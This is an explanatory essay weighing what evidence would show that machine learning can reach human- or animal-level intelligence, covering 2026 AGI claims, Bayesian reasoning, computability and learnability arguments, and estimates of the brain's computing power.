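# What Evidence Would Show That Machine Learning Can Reach Biological-Level Intelligence

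## What the claim says and how evidence could bear on it

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data or feedback, without a person writing each rule. Biological-level intelligence means matching humans or other animals in what they can do, how little experience they need to learn it, and how well they cope with changed conditions. The question of whether machine learning can reach that level is about as old as the computer. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing, who thought it too hard to write out rules for answering every question, proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that idea drew him into the field. In September 2026 he and the head of the chip maker Nvidia announced,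 in slightly different words, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was here. AGI means a system as broadly capable as a human, though definitions differ a good deal.

Nearly all the systems in dispute are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The input is a set of numbers that represent words or pixels. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces numbers that represent an answer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. To train the network, a program measures its error on an example, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce that error, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model is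 trained mainly to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good result, such as a program that runs correctly. "Current methods" means large neural networks trained in these ways and run on digital chips, together with the tools and memory that people attach to them.

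Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that learning to predict the next word can lead to general ability. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he holds that predicting text well requires both grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, so a system that learns this one narrow task can also learn to do many others.

### Four claims

Someone who says that AI can match human or animal intelligence may mean any of four things:

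1. The in-principle claim: some computer, running some program, could do it.
2. The network claim: some neural network could do it, with weights found by training.
3. The current-methods claim: the methods in use now could do it, given more scale and refinement.
4. The forecast: current methods will do it.

The forecast implies the current-methods claim, which implies the network claim, which in turn implies the in-principle claim. If no computer could ever match a brain, all four are false. Nobody can consistently consider one of these claims more probable than another that it implies. But a finding can make the in-principle claim much more credible without affecting the credibility of the other three.

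Suppose neuroscientists mapped all of a mouse's neurons and the connections between them (its connectome), ran the map as a simulation, and got something that behaved like a mouse. That would settle the in-principle claim, at least for mice. But the neuroscientists would have copied wiring that evolution and one mouse's life had already produced, so the simulation would give no evidence about whether training could produce the same behavior from random weights.

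Or suppose somebody invented a training procedure quite unlike today's, and a network trained with it learned to drive in an afternoon. That would strongly support the network claim but add little support for the current-methods claim, and might even count against it if the improvement came entirely from the new procedure. Yann LeCun, who helped to invent the networks behind modern image recognition, holds roughly the views that such a result would support. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April that machines can reach human-like intelligence but need a new approach to do it.

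LeCun supports this with a calculation, reported in the Chinese news article *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (IT之家, 2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion word-pieces, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that is somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, receiving some 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, or about 115 terabytes in total. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. This doesn't follow from the calculation alone, because the two totals are about equal, so the quantity of data cannot explain the difference between the child and the model. The argument needs a further premise, that children learn things about physics and cause from sight that text leaves out. Raw bytes are also a doubtful measure, since one moment of vision looks much like the next.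 Finally, the conclusion is about training on text alone, but current methods also include reinforcement learning and tools.

Even if machine learning could reach biological-level intelligence, whether it will depends partly on people's choices. On 6 September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay arguing that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace. A very strong new model is evidence for the current-methods claim, but if it also frightens its makers or a government into stopping, it counts against any forecast with a near date. A forecast with no date is consistent with any delay that isn't permanent, so it is hard to refute but not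 very informative.

### What would count as biological-level

Performance, sample efficiency (how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill) and coping with change do not have to occur together, and the well-known definitions of AGI focus on different ones. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers only performance, so a system could meet it after training on a million times more text than any person has ever read.

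ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests built from unfamiliar puzzles, defines AGI instead as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. The definition comes from its co-founder François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, after allowing for its priors (what it had built in at the start), its experience, and how much the tasks differ from anything it has encountered. Chollet makes these allowances because, he argues, a developer with unlimited data can train a system to be skilled at any given task, which hides how well the system generalizes. His measure also covers coping with change, since the tasks that matter are the ones the developers did not foresee. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, sets a higher standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human being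 and would have read far less.

Comparisons of sample efficiency depend on which experience counts as training. Speaking in Seoul in October, LeCun said that any teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a "level 5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). But the teenager has spent about sixteen years seeing and moving before the first lesson. Counting those years as training narrows the gap between human and machine but hardly closes it.

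A related dispute is about what counts as learning. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, and it carries information from one day to the next by writing notes and reading them back. The interviewer at Stratechery wondered whether AGI would require a model that learns continuously. Brockman called the mechanism a detail. He cares whether the whole system adapts to its user, and he thinks notes have worked much better than anyone had reason to expect. Current methods include memory, so he can fairly count the notes. Whether notes are enough to cope with a really changed situation has to be settled by testing rather than by a definition of learning.

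Biological intelligence also has no single level. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Matching a crow or a honeybee is a different standard, and in some ways a harder one for a machine that has never had a body. A system's range of abilities can also vary separately from how good it is at each of them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but does little else, while the first large language models could attempt many tasks but were barely articulate.

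The word "threshold" has two senses. It can mean a mark that somebody chose on a gradual scale, such as one metre in a child's growth, or an abrupt change in the thing itself, such as water freezing, which happens whether or not anyone measures it. Brockman used to expect AGI to arrive in something like the second sense, at a moment that everyone would recognize. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, he now says that it has come in bits and pieces. If so, whether AGI has arrived depends as much on the chosen mark as on the machine, and two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

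### Weighing an observation

Bayes' rule describes how an observation should change a degree of belief, and its simplest form uses odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim H and an observation E,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction is the odds before the observation, and the left-hand side is the odds after it. The fraction between them is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

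Suppose a model masters a brand-new video game in as many hours as a person needs. Using invented numbers, let the chance of seeing this within a year be 60% if the current-methods claim is true and 20% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 3 if this happens. Someone who began at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75%, and someone who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to 1 to 3, or 25%. The two still disagree, though both have updated correctly. If the year passes without such a model, the ratio is 40% over 80%, or one half, and the person who began at even odds should drop to 33%.

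Now suppose the developers had trained the model on hundreds of very similar games. Success would then have been more likely even if the claim were false, say 50% instead of 20%. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the person who started at even odds moves up to only 55%. Most disputes over AI test results are about how likely success would be if the claim were false. In October, for instance, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers attributed the record scores of OpenAI's newest model more to heavy prompt optimization than to general intelligence. A second success of the same kind does not multiply the odds by the full ratio again if one hidden cause would have produced both.

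The same evidence can also have different likelihood ratios for different claims. The simulated mouse has a huge ratio for the in-principle claim but a ratio close to 1 for the current-methods claim.

Direct evidence is observation of a system doing, or failing to do, the thing in question under suitable conditions. Indirect evidence bears on the claim only through some further assumption. In Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, the economist Basil Halperin gives an example of each. His direct evidence concerns a very small task. He asked GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, to move his old playlists from one music service to another. The model succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

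Halperin's other evidence comes from the bond market. He reasons that AGI would speed up economic growth, and that each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Growth of 10% would then go with real rates near 10%, and rates are nowhere near that level. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, but Halperin attributes some of that rise to spending by the big data-centre companies. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a point, on average, around major model releases. Drawing a conclusion about machines from this evidence requires assuming that AGI would raise growth soon, that growth would raise rates, and that bond investors are good judges of AI. Even if all three assumptions hold, the evidence concerns the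 forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain date, and hardly bears on what current methods could do.

### One success, many failures

One success, under conditions that rule out trickery and luck, is enough to show that a machine can do something, but no number of failures can show that no machine ever will, because they don't cover the machines that nobody has built. Computer programs lost to the best Go players for decades. Each loss was sound evidence about the program that lost, but the losses did not show that every later program would lose, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

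By Bayes' rule, each failure still lowers the odds on claims about similar machines, and a long run of failures across varied designs should lower confidence considerably. But failures alone cannot reduce it to zero. That requires an argument with a premise about all machines. Physicists reject perpetual motion because energy is conserved, not mainly because attempts to build such machines have failed. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith attempt an argument of this general kind against machine intelligence.

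The asymmetry helps believers less than it may seem to, because AGI is a claim about one machine and a range of tasks. One success proves only that a machine can do that task, so showing generality takes successes across the range. One persistent failure at something any ordinary person can do is enough to show that the machine currently lacks generality. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, said that a full score on it would not prove AGI, but that as long as it remained unsolved, one could be confident that AGI had not been reached.

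The successes must also belong to the same machine. Within days of the September announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof survives outside scrutiny, it is excellent evidence that some machine can do first-rate mathematics. But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that GPT-6 Astra, the product whose generality was under discussion, only formalized and verified the proof, which came from a more capable internal model.

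### Who holds what in late 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition and closed the briefing by welcoming everyone to the AGI era. He had been vaguer in the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He has been firmer about the methods. In April he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models can go was over and that the answer was AGI, which asserts both the current-methods claim and the forecast.

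Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived, and credited Astra. Neither he nor Brockman named a test or a standard of evidence, as AGI Society notes. Huang had said much the same about earlier systems in March, when, Fortune (2026) reported, he accepted the podcaster Lex Fridman's definition of AGI as an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web. Huang may still be right, but he would quite probably have written the post whether or not AGI had arrived, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Brockman has an interest too, though he also has inside knowledge of the system. Some people without a product to sell agree that human-level AI is here, including Chen and colleagues in a comment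 in *Nature*, and Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Marcus had long argued that scaling alone does not produce AGI, for instance in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025). He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, have drawn up ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and Marcus would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, which seems fair, given that very few well-educated adults could write such a screenplay. Halperin says that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Goertzel,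 who has been using Astra, finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Doing the same work faster is compatible with human-level ability, so only the lack of a creative spark would count against it.

These critics mostly deny that today's systems have biological-level intelligence, or that further work along the same lines will produce it, but they do not deny that machine learning could reach it in principle. LeCun certainly doesn't. He founded a company, AMI Labs, and argues for systems that learn how the physical world works, so he has a stake in the failure of language models. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises a more basic problem in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), which is that adequate methods for measuring machine cognition do not yet exist. Hanna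 and Bender reject the term AGI as too vague to refer to any particular technology.

The view that AGI is impossible is rarer. Landgrebe and Smith hold it, for reasons meant to apply to every machine. Popular versions tend to claim less. Sammons (2026), in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*, argues that AI covers only a small part of what people call intelligence, and concludes that AGI will not come soon, "if ever", which leaves open whether it is possible in principle.

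## Arguments from physics and the theory of computation

The oldest argument that a machine could be intelligent is that brains are intelligent and brains are physical objects. Proponents usually add that a computer can simulate any physical system, so it could simulate a brain. They also say that a neural network can approximate any continuous function, so some network could respond to the world as a brain does. Critics dispute every part of this argument. Some also argue that machine learning could never produce human-level intelligence, or could not do so in any realistic amount of time.

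### The brain as an existence proof

Matter can be arranged so that it thinks. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept this in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, although they argue that AGI is impossible. They call their position a version of strict materialism.

The brain is weaker evidence about what computers can do. In 1850, the existence of birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not that a steam engine could power it. Brains are made of living cells, and they were not trained from random weights, since evolution had shaped nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years. The brain therefore supports the in-principle claim, that some computer running some program could match it, only if we add a premise that connects brains to computers.

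### Simulating a physical system

People often take that premise from the Church–Turing thesis, which is too weak to support it. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed in the 1930s that a Turing machine (an idealized computer with unlimited memory) can compute anything a person could calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, point out that many writers misread this as meaning that a Turing machine can simulate any machine. A Turing machine takes a finite input, works alone, and gives a finite output if it stops, whereas an animal acts, sees what its action did, and acts again in real time. Petters and Jung argue that a model of the mind needs features like this interaction and real-time operation. They agree, though, that no such feature allows a system to compute a function that a Turing machine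 can't. Ordinary computers also already interact with their surroundings and run in real time.

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed something closer to what the argument needs. According to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch showed that a Turing machine does not meet this standard for quantum systems, and introduced the universal quantum computer as a machine that does. In quantum mechanics, a closed system has a state and a Hamiltonian, H, which encodes the energies and forces in it. Over a time t, the state changes by the operator

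$$U(t)=e^{-iHt/\hbar}$$

where ħ is a constant of nature. Given H and the starting state, a quantum computer can work out the later state as accurately as anyone likes. If a brain is a system of this kind, a computer can simulate it.

Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that the principle is a conjecture about physics and not a theorem, although physicists have not found a process that breaks it. They are also right that the argument assumes that H and the starting state are given. For a brain, this means describing some 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly exchange energy with them, and nobody can measure all of that. An ordinary computer could not even store the description, since a general quantum state of only 300 two-state particles takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

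These are good reasons not to expect a particle-by-particle copy of anyone's brain. But the in-principle claim is only that a suitable program exists, whether or not anyone can find it or wait for it to finish. Practical hopes depend on a different assumption, that intelligence does not depend on most of the molecular detail, so a much coarser description would be enough. This has some support, because people keep thinking while the molecules in their brains move at random. Landgrebe and Smith hold that intelligent behavior requires the whole system, because disease and drugs harm the brain's functioning even when they disturb only part of it. But the effects of drugs show only that some details matter a great deal, and many people reason well after losing many neurons.

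They also argue that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one history and would forecast an open-ended world no better than the original. But a simulation that coped with the world as well as the original person did would be a machine with human-level intelligence.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects the simulation premise. He developed an argument that the philosopher John Lucas published in 1961. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) lists this argument among the serious challenges to the idea that the mind is a computer. The argument starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed how to take any consistent set of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could apply, and construct a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argues that a mathematician can see that the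 statement is true, so the mathematician cannot merely be following those rules, or any others. Critics usually reply that the argument works only if the rules are consistent, and that people have no infallible way of knowing this about rules as complicated as the ones that might describe their own reasoning.

As Guerzhoy (2026) explains in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in some sense, but not a kind equivalent to a Turing machine's. Neuroscientists could support this view by discovering a physical process in neurons whose outcome no Turing machine can compute, and showing that human reasoning depends on it. They have found no such process. Quantum effects in the brain would not be enough, because a quantum computer, though sometimes much faster, computes only the functions that a Turing machine can.

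### What universal approximation proves

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a neural network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. In the general form that people now usually give, let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded region K, and let σ be any continuous function that is not a polynomial. Then for every tolerance ε > 0, however small, some number of middle units and some weights A, b and C give a network

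$$g(x)=C\,\sigma(Ax+b)\quad\text{with}\quad \sup_{x\in K}\lVert f(x)-g(x)\rVert<\varepsilon$$

Here σ is the nonlinear function in the middle layer, and the condition on the right means that the network's error is below ε everywhere in the region.

If f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, ten middle units are enough to draw a chain of ten straight segments that stays within 0.0025 of the curve. Adding more units can make the error as small as desired. The theorem does not guarantee accuracy outside the region. The last segment continues in a straight line, so at x = 10 this network outputs 18.1 instead of 100.

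The theorem also guarantees only that good weights exist, not that any training procedure will find them from a finite set of examples, and the network may need an enormous number of units. Karl Weierstrass proved a similar guarantee for polynomials in 1885, and people don't take it as evidence that fitting polynomials is a route to AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith add that the theorem assumes a stable function to approximate, whereas the right response to a situation may be different tomorrow. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a fixed function can give different responses as circumstances change if its input includes a record of what has happened so far.

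So the theorem supports half of the network claim. A suitable network exists, but training might not find it. Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, sorted well-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they assert, and found that surprisingly many concern whether training can find the right weights. One is Yann LeCun's complaint that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could presumably represent such a model, so the dispute is about whether training on text alone would produce it.

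### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith say that training will never find the right network. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. If nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system, then no computer, however fast, can reproduce the system's behavior. They regard people and their surroundings as complex systems, which evolve, depend on context, stay out of equilibrium and have no stable set of possible states. Their formal argument rests mainly on the claim that such systems are not ergodic.

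Roughly, a process is ergodic if watching one instance of it for long enough gives the same averages as looking at all possible instances together. More exactly, call a set of states invariant if the process never enters or leaves it. A system is ergodic if every invariant set has probability 0 or 1, so that it does not split into separate regions that histories never leave. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system, for any quantity f with a well-defined average and almost any starting state x,

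$$\frac{f(x)+f(Tx)+f(T^2x)+\dots+f(T^{n-1}x)}{n}\;\longrightarrow\;E[f]\quad\text{as } n \text{ grows}$$

Here T moves the system forward by one step, the left-hand side is the average of f over n moments of one history, and E[f] is the average of f over all states.

Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how the two averages can differ. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical factor per round is √0.9, or about 0.949, a decline of about 5%.

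Suppose four players start with $100 each and play two rounds, and each gets a different one of the four possible results. They finish with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average wealth has grown to $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible players is about $13,000, while the median player has about 52 cents. A few enormous winners account for the average, and almost everyone who keeps playing ends up with next to nothing.

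Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning through the quantity that training minimizes, which is the average error on n examples:

$$\text{average error}=\frac{\ell(f(x_1),y_1)+\dots+\ell(f(x_n),y_n)}{n}$$

Now f is the network, each x is an input, each y is the right answer to it, and ℓ measures the error. Developers use this average to estimate the network's error in use. The standard guarantees for this estimate assume that the examples in training and in use come from the same fixed probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so nobody can sample them adequately. They say a machine in use will therefore always encounter some situations that its training distribution did not cover. If so, a small error in training guarantees nothing about later performance. They conclude that no machine can learn an adequate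 model of intelligence.

But a process can be non-ergodic and still very easy to learn. Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag holding equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, then tosses it forever. The long-run share of heads is either 1 or 0, while the average over all coins is one half, so the process is not ergodic. Anyone who sees the first toss can predict all the others. Peters's gamble is not much harder. A player who knows the two factors can calculate that staking a quarter of their wealth each round, instead of all of it, turns a typical loss of 5% a round into a typical gain of about 0.6%.

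Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this reply. They warn that the gamble does not generalize to real complex systems, which lack its recurrent patterns. But then their conclusion depends on the absence of such patterns, and non-ergodicity does little to support it. The world people live in has many recurrent patterns, since otherwise no animal could learn from experience.

A machine may also handle unfamiliar cases without any guarantee that it will. Most people who learned to drive in Norway would manage in Naples, though nothing guarantees it. Broad training may help machines in a similar way. In Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025), the physicist Miles Cranmer suggests that language models seem to handle unfamiliar cases because their training was so varied that few cases are still unfamiliar to them. If so, broad training makes unfamiliar cases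 rarer, but a model could still fail on a case outside every pattern in its training data, as the small network above did at x = 10.

The biggest gap in the argument is the step from lacking a full model of a complex system to being unable to act well in it. A baseball player can catch a fly ball by running so that the ball seems to rise at a steady rate, without calculating drag, spin or wind. Parents calm a child without a theory of the child's brain. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. "Without any preparation" is too strong, since evolution and childhood prepare a brain for a great deal. But if the brain, a finite physical object, copes with the economy or a dinner party without an adequate mathematical model of either, then coping doesn't require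 such a model, and the lack of one cannot be what stops a machine.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that engineers cannot copy the way the brain copes with novelty, because nobody can model the processes involved. That would rule out machines with this ability only if copying the brain were the only way to get it. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go even though its designers had no model of his brain. To rule out every machine, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that anything able to cope with novelty must defy mathematical description, and the brain's complexity does not show that. Their doubts about networks trained on past text are still worth considering as reasons for a pessimistic forecast about current methods.

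### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant much more to the other side. They assume that thinking is a form of computation and that an algorithm with human-like behavior exists. What they claim to prove is that finding such an algorithm by learning from human behavior would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

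They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw samples from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviors. The samples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A situation s is a string of n bits. For each situation, Bₛ is the set of behaviors that a human might show, out of a set B of all possible behaviors. The problem that they call AI-by-Learning is to find a program, no longer than a given length K, for an algorithm A such that

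$$\Pr_{s\sim D_n}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n)$$

The fraction on the right is the score from random guessing, so the algorithm has to beat guessing by at least ε(n). The engineer has to succeed with a probability of at least δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. This is a very low standard. If every situation called for a yes or a no, and only one answer was human-like, guessing would score 50%. With ε(n) = 1/n² and situations of 100 bits, a score of 50.01% would be enough.

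According to the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Like most results of this kind, the theorem relies on the standard but unproved assumption that no fast method, even one that makes random choices, can solve the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

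The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the samples are strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1. In every instance, either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program, even a slow one, does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable.

Now suppose somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, run the method several times, test each program on fresh samples, and keep the best one. If it beat chance, they would answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method can exist.

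Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look impressive but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They also apply this to single abilities, such as language and reasoning, and to any plan to build a mind piece by piece.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the meaning of D changes during the argument. D is the distribution of human behavior when the engineer's task is described, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast program can sample. A method that quickly learned human behavior but failed on other distributions would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof does not exclude it. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no fast method can learn everything that a fast program can compute, which Guerzhoy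 notes computer scientists already knew.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by substituting other tasks. The proof does not change if D is a distribution of labeled photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that neural networks learned to classify well years ago. The same proof would also imply that no machine can feasibly learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

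He compares the mistake to one about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. SAT is intractable in general, but a fast method exists for formulas in which each clause has only two terms, so calling a particular formula hard requires examining it. Human behavior also has a lot of structure. For example, chess players obey the rules of chess. A learner whose built-in tendencies suit that structure may succeed where a blind search would fail, as image networks did with photographs.

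Children's ability to learn language is a further difficulty for the theorem. A child learns to talk largely from samples of other people's talk, and Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including whatever a child's brain does. If the theorem applied to human behavior, it would seem to rule out a child learning to talk as well. Evolution may have given the child a head start, but nothing in the theorem prevents an engineer from building in a head start too.

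One possible repair is to argue that human behavior is almost arbitrary, because a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including a cipher designed to defeat prediction. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easier if the data include the written steps, and that failing to learn the behavior would be unsurprising if the data omit a secret key. Such a failure wouldn't fall short of human level, since people can't work out a good cipher from examples either. Guerzhoy does not claim to have disproved the theorem's conclusion, and learning human behavior might still turn out to be intractable.

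In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also cites the existence of brains as evidence against claims of intractability. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either every problem in NP has a fast solution (P = NP) or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P and NP differ than accept such an unlikely event. But intractability is about how the required computation grows as problems get larger, and evolution had to succeed only once, with a whole planet and several billion years available. The existence of brains shows that the resources required were finite, but leaves open whether a company could afford them.

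The same point limits what any theorem of this sort can show about AI. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that such results mainly describe the limiting behavior of fully general solutions. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues that finding proofs is provably hard, but cautions that this concerns a problem with infinitely many instances. In 1996 a theorem-proving program settled one of those instances, the Robbins problem in algebra, and AI systems have since proved other open conjectures. According to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP without breaking cryptographic codes, which are designed to be hard to break.

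Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* without citing the reply, and wrote that the sun would die out before machine learning created AGI. Van Rooij says again in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* that no amount of training will bring AI systems to human-level cognition. Unless somebody shows that human behavior is one of the hard distributions, the theorem should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely the current-methods claim is to be true.

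### What each argument predicts

The argument from physics predicts that neuroscientists will not find anything in the brain that a computer could not simulate in principle. Finding the uncomputable process that Penrose proposes would refute it. The argument predicts very little about today's AI and does not imply that current methods will work, so the failures of particular AI systems are hardly evidence against it.

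Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests whose material is kept out of training, constantly renewed and impossible for developers to optimize for, because machines "will not be able to cope with token sequences" (strings of word-pieces) absent from their training. Taken literally, this is already false, because nearly every long conversation is a new sequence, and so is a proof of an open problem. Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge that models still show measurable, if more modest, performance on tests designed to keep out leaked questions.

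Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean sequences whose underlying patterns are new. Testers would have to specify in advance what counts as a new pattern, or a critic could always attribute a success to the training data. If a system then performed reliably as conditions kept changing, that would be strong evidence against their view. Repeated failure would support their doubts about current methods, but they accept that failures on particular tests cannot show that AGI is impossible.

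Van Rooij and colleagues predict that rigorous tests will quickly show AI systems behaving in qualitatively different ways from people. Van Rooij and Guest allow that a system may imitate people on narrow, well-defined tasks. But the 2024 paper also states that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". If every success is attributed to a weak test, no test result can count against the theory. Human-likeness is also different from ability, since a chess program can beat every human player with moves that no human would choose.

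A more informative experiment would measure how the computation needed for training grows as situations become more complicated. If the computation needed to reach a fixed level of human-likeness doubled with every few extra bits of relevant detail, that would be evidence that human behavior is one of the hard distributions, which the proof by van Rooij and colleagues does not provide. If it grew only as a modest power of the amount of detail, that would be evidence that engineers do not face the worst case in their theorem.

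## Comparisons with the brain's computing power, wiring and activity

A brain fits inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, so the computation behind human intelligence must be limited. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would let a computer do any mental task that a brain can do, given the right software. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts for the estimate.

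### Four estimates of the brain's computing power

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the signals that pass between brain cells. Neurons send brief electrical pulses called spikes, which affect other neurons across junctions called synapses. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect of each one, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects this range to cover learning as well, and the brain's slower chemical signals to add little.

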